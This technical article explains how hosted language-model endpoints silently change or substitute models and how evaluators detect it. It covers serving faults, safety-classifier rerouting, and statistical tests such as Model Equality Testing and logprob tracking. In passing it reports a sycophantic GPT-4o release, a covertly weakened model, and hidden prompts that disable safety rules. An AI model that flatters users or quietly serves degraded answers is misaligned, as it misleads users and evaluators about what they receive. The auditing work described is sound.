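The second fault began on 25 August, when a wrong setting on some servers gave high probabilities to tokens that should rarely appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers, and syntax errors in code. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. A coding benchmark would have recorded the syntax errors as the model's own mistakes.

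The third fault was in the step that chooses each token. A server often limits the random draw to the most likely tokens, for example those that together make up 99% of the probability. Finding them means sorting a list spread across dozens of chips, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate method. With certain batch sizes and settings, this method could return completely wrong results and drop the most likely token. If that token had a probability of 95%, the server would then draw from the tokens that shared the remaining 5%.

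Anthropic had added a workaround for a related fault in December 2024, and it also hid this one. Engineers removed the workaround when they rewrote the code in late August 2025, because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower.

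Anthropic had already reported a separate serving fault that affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours (Willison, 2025).

The deletion of old reasoning in Claude Code was also a fault, although the feature behind it was deliberate. After an hour without activity, a session's prefix cache would have expired, so the next message would require processing the whole conversation again. To reduce that cost, Anthropic decided to delete the older reasoning once at that point. Because of a programming error, Claude Code kept deleting it on every later turn, leaving the model with less and less record of why it had made its earlier decisions. The deletions also changed the text at the start of each prompt, causing further cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users ran through their quotas unusually fast.

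### When a different model answers

In January 2026, Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* reports finding the switch through automatic monitoring, which also revealed changes that no provider had disclosed. Together AI had announced this one publicly, but a customer who missed the announcement could keep using the old name and receive answers without an error. The old name included a size and a version number, and the weights were public, so an evaluator had good reason to think the model behind it was fixed.

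Safety systems can also change which model answers. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a classifier in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, flags suspicious cybersecurity requests and sends them to the less capable GPT-5.2. Codex displays a notice, and the `model` field in the response log shows which model answered. After repeated flags, OpenAI may reroute all of an account's requests. In OpenAI's API, suspicious traffic can instead lead to a `cyber_policy` error or a temporary loss of access, and OpenAI's documentation doesn't mention a switch to another model.

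Anthropic treats flagged requests differently in its apps and its API. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that in the apps, a less capable model answers, with a notice and a label. For Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic sends flagged requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 5 and those about cyberattack techniques to Opus 4.8. The filters check everything the model reads, including search results and files, so a web page can trigger a switch during an agent's task.

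Fable 5 refuses flagged requests by default in the API. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* (June 2026), a refusal arrives with the normal success code and a `stop_reason` of `refusal`. If the filter acts before the model has written anything, the answer is empty, and a harness that checks only for error codes will mark it wrong. Developers can instead name up to three fallback models, and the response then includes which one answered.

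Even then, a harness can record the wrong model. If the filter interrupts a streamed answer, another model finishes it, but the start of the stream has already listed Fable 5 as the model. The harness has to read the usage record at the end to detect the switch. For about an hour after a switch, turns in the same conversation may go straight to the fallback model without the marker that normally shows where one model took over. If the fallback model is overloaded, the API returns a refusal, so the number of unanswered questions can depend on server load.

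The way an evaluation handles refused questions can decide a model's ranking. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports two scores that the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 on GPQA-Diamond. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and placed second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but scored 55.56% and placed 94th when refusals counted as wrong. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered about 38% of the questions in a score published under Fable 5's name. Across all of Vals AI's tests, counting refusals as wrong lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because the filters rarely acted outside a few subjects.

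Claude Code recorded a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event, not in the answer. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, had to use these logs to separate the results. Claude Code with Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over. The two groups contained different tasks, so the switch may not explain the whole gap.

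Anthropic briefly went further and weakened some answers without telling the user. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, the system card (its safety report on the model) disclosed a safeguard for requests about building frontier language models. According to an excerpt quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training. Fable 5 would still answer, so the model name in the response would not have shown that the safeguard had been applied.

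Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The share could have been far higher in a benchmark of AI research tasks, which the safeguard targeted. The day after the release, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company would make the safeguard visible after an outcry from researchers. Anthropic said that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses. It had chosen invisible ones to release the model sooner, and called this the wrong trade-off.

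### What user complaints can establish

User complaints are weak evidence that a model has changed. If a service has a million users a day and one in a thousand gets an unusually bad run of answers by chance, a thousand people will have reason to complain that day even if the model hasn't changed. Few of them will have sent the same prompt before and after the supposed change. Narayanan and Kapoor mention another explanation, that people notice more of a model's limitations the longer they use it.

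Users can also correctly notice a problem but mistake its cause. In 2025, Anthropic denied users' claims that it was reducing quality to cope with demand, but real faults were causing many of the bad answers. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed contradictory. The same thing happened with Claude Code in 2026, when Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

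A provider's denial of drift is not strong evidence that a model's answers have stayed the same. In an April 2024 comment that Willison reproduced, Anthropic's Jason Clinton saw no way for drift to happen because the model file never changed. The 2025 faults show that an unchanged file can still produce worse answers.

Complaints that a model has changed are more useful when they come with logs, because a model can seem different for many reasons. In February 2026, a Codex user noticed that GPT-5.3-Codex had become slower and felt different. The user turned on logging and found that `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` had answered, according to the Hacker News post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026).

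InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes a larger audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files straight away, and was reasoning less deeply. These symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic later identified, although Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit. In 2025, Anthropic credited detailed community reports with helping it isolate earlier faults.

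### Why a provider's own tests can miss a fault

A fault that affects few requests has little effect on a benchmark average. Suppose a model normally answers 70% of questions correctly, but only 60% when requests are misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average falls by 0.08 percentage points. Even if 16% are, it falls by only 1.6 points. By the sample-size formula used earlier for busy and quiet hours, detecting the 1.6-point drop would take about 12,900 answers from before the fault began and as many from after. Detecting the 0.08-point drop would take more than five million in each group.

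Collecting more answers doesn't help if the test never reaches the faulty part of the system. After the 2025 routing error, Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also found that its existing benchmarks had missed the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules made the faults harder to reproduce by limiting engineers' access to the conversations where they had appeared.

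The Claude Code fault got through human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a benchmark that starts every task in a fresh session would not have found it. An unrelated change to the display hid the fault in most of Anthropic's own sessions, and many staff were using a different build from the public one. Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026) estimated that he sent more prompts in such sessions than in new ones.

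The tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release the sycophantic version of GPT-4o did not include one for sycophancy. Its benchmark results looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but user approval was a poor way to detect a model that had become too eager to please. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

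## Testing whether an endpoint serves the model it claims

A provider's own tests can miss a fault, so an evaluator may want to check the service independently. This is easiest with a trusted reference, usually a copy of the same open weights running on the evaluator's own machine. The evaluator sends the same prompts to the reference and the endpoint many times and tests whether both give the same distribution of answers. Comparing single answers doesn't work, even at temperature zero. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several hosted copies of two open models, and the outputs never exactly matched those of their local copies.

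The test is for evaluators who can afford to generate a few hundred short answers on rented hardware, but not a full evaluation. An evaluator who can run the whole benchmark locally doesn't need the endpoint.

### How Model Equality Testing works

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) introduced the best-known method. Its main experiments used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a fragment of Wikipedia text. Each source gave about ten answers per prompt at temperature 1, with a limit of 50 tokens per answer.

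The test then measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions where they have the same token or character:

$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}[y_i=y'_i]$$

Each bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and *L* is the maximum length. This similarity score is called the Hamming kernel, after the Hamming distance, which counts the positions that differ. For example, "cat" and "cut" score 2 because they match in two positions.

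The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each source to the average similarity between them. With *P* for the reference and *Q* for the endpoint, it is

$$\text{MMD}=\bar{k}_{PP}+\bar{k}_{QQ}-2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

If the two distributions are the same, an answer from the endpoint resembles a reference answer as much as two reference answers resemble each other, so the estimate is close to zero.

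Suppose we prompt for a three-letter word beginning with "c". The reference returns "cat", "cat", "car" and "cot", and the endpoint returns "cut", "cut", "cup" and "cup".

| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Matching letters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference with reference | 6 | 12 | 2.00 |
| Endpoint with endpoint | 6 | 14 | 2.33 |
| Reference with endpoint | 16 | 22 | 1.375 |

The MMD is 2.00 + 2.33 − 2 × 1.375 = 1.58. To see how often chance would produce a value this high, the evaluator pools the eight answers, divides them into two groups of four in every possible way, and recalculates the MMD each time. If both sources had the same distribution, every division would be equally likely. Of the 70 divisions, only the real one and the same division with its groups swapped reach 1.58. The next highest value is 0.71. The *p*-value is therefore 2/70 = 0.029, and the evaluator rejects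 the hypothesis of equal distributions at the usual 5% level.

Realistic sample sizes allow too many divisions to try, so the software tries a random selection, often 1,000. Gao and colleagues mostly drew extra answers from the reference instead of shuffling, but found the same trends with both methods. Response caches must be off, because copied answers raise the similarity within the endpoint's sample and can cause a rejection by themselves.

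### What the test can detect

The power of a test is the chance that it finds a difference that really exists. Across quantised and watermarked versions of five models, the median power was 77.4%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written.) That figure comes from comparing tokens. Commercial services often return only text, so a real audit has to compare characters, which makes the test weaker. Gao and colleagues measured this with Llama 3.1 8B as the reference:

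| What the endpoint really serves | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B or GPT-4o mini | 100% |
| The same model at 4 bits | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% |
| The same model with a watermark | 32% |
| The same model at 8 bits | 7% |

The test rejects 8-bit quantised models 7% of the time, but it also wrongly rejects about 5% of identical models, so it almost never detects the quantisation. It is much better at detecting fine-tuning, which it did more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when those examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

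### How hosted copies of the same weights differ

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies, serving four Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Eleven endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. No test cost more than a dollar. Answers from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from the reference about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, and they seemed less varied, which a lower temperature could explain. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the paper says that no provider saw the results before publication.

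*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of the security of hosted models, still cites the 11 failures, although they describe services as they were more than two years ago. Newer comparisons cover fewer models. In November 2025, *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to 2,000 prompts from five providers of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero. The team fed each answer into a local copy and measured how far each token fell below the local model's first choice. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further away. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template (the markup a server puts around messages before the model reads them) with an older system prompt. Karvonen and colleagues think this probably explains much of the difference.

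*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared benchmark scores at 19 endpoints serving gpt-oss-120B. Accuracy ranged from 80.5% to 86.2% on the coding test HumanEval+ and from 41.5% to 51.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The six endpoints sold as 8-bit or "turbo" averaged 9 points lower on AIME than the 13 listed as 16-bit. The paper is weak evidence that precision explains the differences between endpoints. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so the 9.5-point range amounts to about three questions, and the paper's abstract gives the range as 12.5 points. *Token Arena* also lists Together's standard endpoint as 16-bit, although Together itself discloses a four-bit format.

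### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Model Equality Testing needs several answers to each prompt. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint, but 100 from the local copy.

The local model first scores every answer. At each position in the answer, it lists all possible next tokens from most to least likely and finds the actual token's place in that list. The score is the average logarithm of these places, so an answer full of unlikely tokens scores high. The evaluator then compares the endpoint answer's score with those of the 100 local answers. If 62 local answers score lower and 4 tie with it, the endpoint answer's rank is 0.62 plus a random fraction of 0.04.

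If the endpoint serves the same model in the same way, its answer is simply one more draw from the same distribution. It is then equally likely to land anywhere in the order, so over many prompts the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures the departure from an even spread. It sorts the *n* ranks from lowest (*r*<sub>1</sub>) to highest (*r<sub>n</sub>*), compares each with its place in a perfectly even spread, and adds up the squared gaps and a small constant:

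$$\omega^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i-\frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

For four prompts, evenly spread ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give ω² = 0.02, which is no cause for suspicion. Ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, enough to reject at the 5% level. In that case the endpoint repeatedly returns words to which the reference model assigns unusually low probability.

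Zhu and colleagues compared the two methods using 100 endpoint answers for each. They varied the share of requests sent to the altered model from 0 to 100% and averaged the chance of detection over that range, so even a very good test scores below 1.

| Alteration | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
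| Llama 3.2 3B at 8 bits | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Hidden prompts that disable safety rules | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

The rank-based test also did better when a different model answered. It detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through them. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit versions of the model. Different answers can have the same score, so evenly spread ranks do not prove the models are identical.

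### When only some requests go to another model

A gateway or an overloaded provider may send only part of the traffic to a different model. If a share *q* of the requests goes elsewhere, the endpoint's distribution moves only a fraction *q* of the way towards the other model's. Because MMD is a squared distance, it shrinks to

$$q^2\times\text{MMD}(P,Q)$$

With *q* = 0.2, only 4% of the original signal remains, and the evaluator needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect it.

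Cai and colleagues ran Model Equality Testing on Llama models of 70 billion parameters. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version, the test rejected about 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an unaltered model. With smaller models, it usually rejected close to 5% of the time even when every answer came from the 8-bit version.

Other text-only methods did no better at detecting quantised models. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the original models' answers from those of 8-bit versions, but their accuracy was 48.7% to 51.7%, about the same as guessing. Asking a model to identify itself revealed at most its family and developer. They found logprobs more sensitive, but an evaluator needs a service that returns them and a local copy of the model for comparison.

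Collecting 25 times as many answers would still be affordable for many small models, but a sample that large would also pick up harmless differences. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same weights on two types of GPU, the MMD test reported a difference in 8% to 14% of trials with only 100 answers, instead of the intended 5%. An evaluator should therefore first test the reference against itself on different hardware, and treat an endpoint as suspect only if it differs from the reference by more than those hardware runs differ from each other.

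A provider could also treat audit queries differently from ordinary ones, so a pass is evidence only about the requests in the test.

### What a failed test does not show

These tests compare the behaviour of whole systems, so an endpoint with the right weights can still fail for many reasons. Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service failed the MMD test because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the rejection rate fell from 100% to 21%.

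Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, measured how much system prompts affect test results. They kept the weights, settings and template of five small models fixed and added one of three system messages: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant.", or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Model Equality Testing found a difference in 10 of the 15 cases, and the rank-based test found one in 8. With only the single space added, three of the five models failed Model Equality Testing.

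Wang and colleagues propose testing a model's actions instead of its text. Their test gives the model 20 tasks, each with several tools that would do the job equally well, and records which tool it picks over 50 attempts per task. A model's choices are stable, and a system prompt rarely changes them. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and wrongly flagged a model as different in only 1 of the 15 cases involving a system prompt. On nine OpenRouter endpoints, where nobody outside the providers knows which verdicts are right, it flagged two, while Model Equality Testing flagged eight and the rank-based test seven.

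Whether a rejection caused by a hidden prompt is a false alarm depends on what the test is meant to detect. Wang and colleagues count it as one because they want to know whether the provider swapped the model. Zhu and colleagues say the test should catch a hidden prompt that disables safety rules. An evaluator who will publish a score under the model's name has reason to worry about both swapped models and hidden prompts, since either can change the score.

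When an endpoint fails the test, counting tokens can help find the cause. The evaluator counts the tokens in a prompt locally, using the official template, and compares the total with the number the service reports. If the service's count is higher by a constant amount, this suggests that the service adds text. In a scan of 75 OpenRouter endpoints, Wang and colleagues found that 44% deviated from the official template. The evaluator should also confirm that both sides of the comparison use the same temperature, length limit and other sampling settings, then repeat the test.

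A real change to the model may not affect its benchmark scores. When Gao and colleagues compared MMD with differences in accuracy on the coding test HumanEval, MMD explained only about 39% of the variation. Some pairs of models had a large MMD but equal accuracy, often because both failed nearly every problem in different ways. Cai and colleagues found that an 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on MMLU and 87.5% on GSM8K, compared with 78.2% and 88.4% for the original. The smaller Llama 3 8B lost more, dropping from 20.4% to 15.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems. After a failed test, the evaluator still has to run a sample of the benchmark on both the endpoint and the reference to learn whether the difference affects the score.

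### Closed models

Only the developer can run a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6 locally, but others can check a reseller against the developer's API. Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with the same models on OpenAI's API, and all nine passed the tool-choice test.

Unofficial resellers are riskier. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they send requests. Code linked to 187 research papers used them. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints at three of these services, and 11 failed a check that identifies models by their style of answering. On MedQA, a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. The researchers caution that a lower score alone does not show which model answered,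 and that a match with another model's style is evidence of substitution but not proof.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check a reseller by asking its model to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Different models strongly favour different options. The method sends each of five prompts 50 times and compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from a trusted endpoint. For the four models in the cost analysis, a check cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents and was correct more than 99.5% of the time.

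The counts can also show how much traffic goes elsewhere, if the evaluator has stored answers from the substitute model too. Suppose the official model picks 7 in 60% of its answers, the substitute picks it in 10%, and the reseller's answers contain it 50% of the time. The substitute's share is then

$$\frac{60-50}{60-10}=20\%$$

Miao and colleagues combine all the options and prompts in one estimate. In simulations of an even mixture of models, that estimate was typically off by about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per prompt. They did not test it on live services that mix models. Their method is also sensitive to settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of checks after small changes, such as a neutral system prompt, but GPT-6 Sol failed every check after larger ones, such as an added persona.

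None of these tests can verify the developer's own API, because there is no independent reference for it unless the developer offers hardware attestation. If a second authorised company hosts the same snapshot, the evaluator can compare the two services, but a difference would not show which one departs from the intended model. The evaluator can also compare the endpoint's answers with its earlier ones. This can reveal changes over time, but not whether the original model was the right one.

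## Watching an endpoint for changes over time

An evaluator without a trusted copy of a model can still save some of an endpoint's answers at the start of a study and compare later answers with them. The comparison has to be cheap enough to repeat daily or hourly, and sensitive enough to catch a change before it affects much of the data.

### Why a benchmark score is a slow alarm

Rerunning a benchmark regularly can show whether a model's score has moved, but sampling noise makes this slow. If accuracy falls from 70% to 67%, an 80% chance of detecting the fall requires about 3,750 independent answers in each period, by the sample-size formula used earlier for busy and quiet hours. That is 19 full runs of GPQA-Diamond before the change and 19 after it. Asking the same questions in both periods reduces the number, because differences in difficulty cancel out, but frequent checks would still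 be expensive. Chauvin and colleagues describe DailyBench, a 2025 project that ran five models through a version of the benchmark collection HELM Lite four times a day. It cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days because of the expense.

### Tracking log probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues' own method, logprob tracking, costs about 14 cents a year. Every hour, the harness sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records the logprobs of the most likely first tokens. Most changes to the weights or the serving software should shift these logprobs slightly, even if they have nothing to do with the letter "x".

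Logprobs also vary a little between identical requests because of rounding. In August 2025, GPT-4.1's logprobs for this prompt fluctuated around steady averages for two weeks. The method therefore compares averages from two periods:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{\text{ before}}-\bar a_i^{\text{ after}}\right|$$

Here *ā<sub>i</sub>* is the average logprob of token *i* in one period, and *n* is the number of distinct tokens the service listed in either period. If a token is missing from one response, the method assigns it the lowest logprob in that response, since its true logprob cannot be higher.

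Suppose the service lists two tokens. Before a change their probabilities are 60% and 30%, and afterwards they are 57% and 33%.

| Token | Average logprob before | Average logprob after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.51 | −0.56 | 0.05 |
| B | −1.20 | −1.11 | 0.09 |

*S* is the average of the two differences, 0.07. If single logprobs typically vary by 0.01, averages of ten from an unchanged endpoint would usually differ by less than 0.005, so 0.07 would be clear evidence of a change. A permutation test, like the one in Model Equality Testing, gives a *p*-value for this comparison. An evaluator who saw only the text would need about 4,200 answers in each period to detect that token A had become 3 percentage points less common.

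To measure how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model. It trains the model further on 1 to 512 example conversations, deletes some of its weights, or adds random noise to the weights. They applied the benchmark to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table below gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that comparing the original with an altered version gives a higher test statistic than comparing the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

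| Method | AUC | Yearly cost at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on collecting one answer per prompt each hour. Each test used ten answers per prompt from each version, so at that rate it takes ten hours to collect enough new answers for a test.

The 95% intervals for logprob tracking (0.864 to 0.958) and the algebra questions (0.802 to 0.944) overlap, so the clearest advantage of logprob tracking is its lower price. The algebra questions probably did well because the researchers compared accuracy question by question. In a total score, gains on some questions would have offset losses on others.

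Logprob tracking detected smaller changes than the other two methods. In TinyChange's weight-deletion tests, it reached an AUC of 0.9 with 0.1% of the weights deleted, while the algebra questions needed about 6% and Model Equality Testing needed 50%. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. One step of LoRA changed the smallest model's weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

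### How often live endpoints changed

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They had no list of real changes to tune their alarm against, so they chose a strict rule. Each hour, they compared two adjacent windows of 24 answers and reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

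An *S* of 1.0 means the probability of a typical token has changed by a factor of about 2.7. The 0.07 in the example above would not have triggered this alarm. The field study therefore counted only large shifts, although the method can detect much smaller ones.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Combined years of monitoring | Endpoints | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 4.1 | 14 | 2.2 |
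| Lambda | 6 | 3.2 | 18 | 1.9 |
| Nebius | 7 | 8.2 | 36 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 13.0 | 71 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 2.8 | 14 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 6.9 | 19 | 0 |
| All ten providers | 37 | 42.8 | 189 | 0.86 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with public weights, which an evaluator might expect to be the most stable. Two changes appeared on both the free and the paid version of a model, so the 37 probably represent 35 separate events. One change seems to have been harmless. On a Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer.

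OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no recorded changes. At the overall rate they would have had about six, so their stability was probably not luck. But zero changes in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year, and smaller shifts would not have counted as changes.

If changes occur at random at the overall rate, one endpoint has a 7% chance of a large shift during a month-long study. In a study of ten endpoints, the chance of at least one large shift is about 50%.

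None of the providers confirmed a change. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

Most endpoints do not return logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) presents a method that needs only the output text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens have almost identical probabilities.

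When two tokens are tied for most likely, a low temperature makes the output very sensitive to small changes, because dividing the logits by the temperature magnifies any gap between them. Suppose an update raises one of the tied tokens' logits by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises only from 50% to 51.2%. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises from 50% to 99.3%, so an endpoint that used to alternate between two answers now nearly always gives the same one. If the token had already been ahead by 1, its probability at 0.01 would have been practically 100% both before and after the update, so the text would not show the change. The paper proves more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become undetectable on prompts with a single top token and ever easier to detect on prompts with a tie.

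In theory, exact ties should almost never occur. The researchers attribute the many they found to rounding and small variations between identical requests. Their method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), finds border inputs by sending hundreds or thousands of one-token prompts, three times each at temperature zero, and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Trying each prompt three times finds border inputs with the fewest requests unless more than three-quarters of the prompts are border inputs, and on the open models in their tests only about 0.5% to 6% were.

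Testing 1,000 prompts revealed at least one border input on 73% of 131 inexpensive OpenRouter endpoints, and testing 2,000 raised the share to 76%. Border inputs depend on the serving system as well as the model. An earlier search found dozens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own service, but none on Amazon Bedrock after about 5,000 prompts. An evaluator therefore has to search each endpoint separately and may have to search again after a change.

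### False alarms with border inputs

After finding border inputs, the evaluator samples each one many times to record its normal answers, then samples it a few more times at every check. The simplest test raises an alarm if any token appears in one set of answers but not in the other. This almost never misses an endpoint that has settled on one of two tied tokens, but it raises many false alarms. If both tokens still have a 50% chance, the probability that *n* new answers are all the same is

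$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

With three new answers from one prompt, the test's false-alarm rate is 25%. Adding prompts raises the rate, because any one of them can set off the alarm. With five prompts and three new answers from each, it is 1 − 0.75<sup>5</sup> = 76%. Taking eight new answers from a single prompt lowers it to 0.8%.

In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead averaged the total variation distance between old and new answers over several prompts. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's old and new shares of the answers. If the old answers were split 50–50, three new answers split 2–1 give a distance of 0.17, and three identical ones give 0.5. Without a change, all five prompts would give three identical answers only once in 1,024 checks.

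That is still too often for a large monitoring project. The researchers ran 1,219 checks (53 endpoints daily for 23 days), so they could expect about one such coincidence. They therefore counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. If the checks are independent, chance alone would almost never produce this pattern. The rule can still miss real changes. For example, if an endpoint used to split 60–40 between two answers and now always gives the more common one, the distance for that prompt is only 0.4.

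Eight of the 53 endpoints changed persistently. In one case, Together AI redirected an old Mistral model to a different one, as it had announced. In two others, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud may have similarly replaced a DeepSeek model. Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, compared with 0.86 in the logprob study. The comparison is rough because, with so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 5, and the two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules.

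On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.2 a year. Model Equality Testing at temperature zero reached 0.61 at about the same cost and 0.88 at $67. B3IT's price is not directly comparable with the $0.14 for logprob tracking, because the $2.2 pays for a complete test of 15 answers every hour, while the $0.14 pays for one answer an hour.

### Fingerprints made from many short answers

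A more expensive approach uses the same prompts for every endpoint and needs no search. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a system called Stability Monitor. Every few hours, it sends an endpoint 800 requests that each produce a few tokens, and an embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers. For each prompt, the system then calculates the energy distance

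$$E=2\,\bar d_{XY}-\bar d_{XX}-\bar d_{YY}$$

Here *d̄<sub>XY</sub>* is the average distance between an old answer and a new one, and the other two terms are the average distances within the old and new sets. The system adds up the results for all prompts and applies a permutation test.

Leshin and colleagues ran models on their own server and changed one thing at a time. A new model family, a new version, different inference software and a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit weights were each detected by the first fingerprint after the change. It took 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The 8-bit result is better than most text-based tests manage, perhaps because 800 answers is a large sample, but the paper gives only one example.

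### Endpoints that hide logprobs or reasoning

The cheapest tests do not work on many of the newest models. B3IT needs a temperature near zero, and Anthropic tells developers to omit the temperature setting for Claude Fable 5.2. If an endpoint accepts a temperature setting, the evaluator should use exactly the same value throughout. Chauvin found that border inputs at many providers behave differently at a temperature of zero than just above it, and could not explain why.

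Reasoning causes another problem because the model's first token belongs to its reasoning, not its answer. If the service shows the reasoning, the evaluator can compare its first token but must pay for the reasoning tokens. Amazon Bedrock hid the reasoning of both gpt-oss models, so Chauvin and colleagues could not use B3IT on them.

For such models, an evaluator can compare short final answers instead, as Stability Monitor does, but this costs more. If each of 800 requests used 500 hidden reasoning tokens at $12 per million, one fingerprint would cost $4.80. An evaluator might be able to afford that weekly but not hourly.

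A minimum answer length is less of an obstacle, because the evaluator can read the first token and ignore the rest. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models called through OpenRouter, though not through OpenAI's own API. At GPT-4.1's prices, this minimum raises the cost of hourly logprob tracking from $0.14 to about $1.70 a year.

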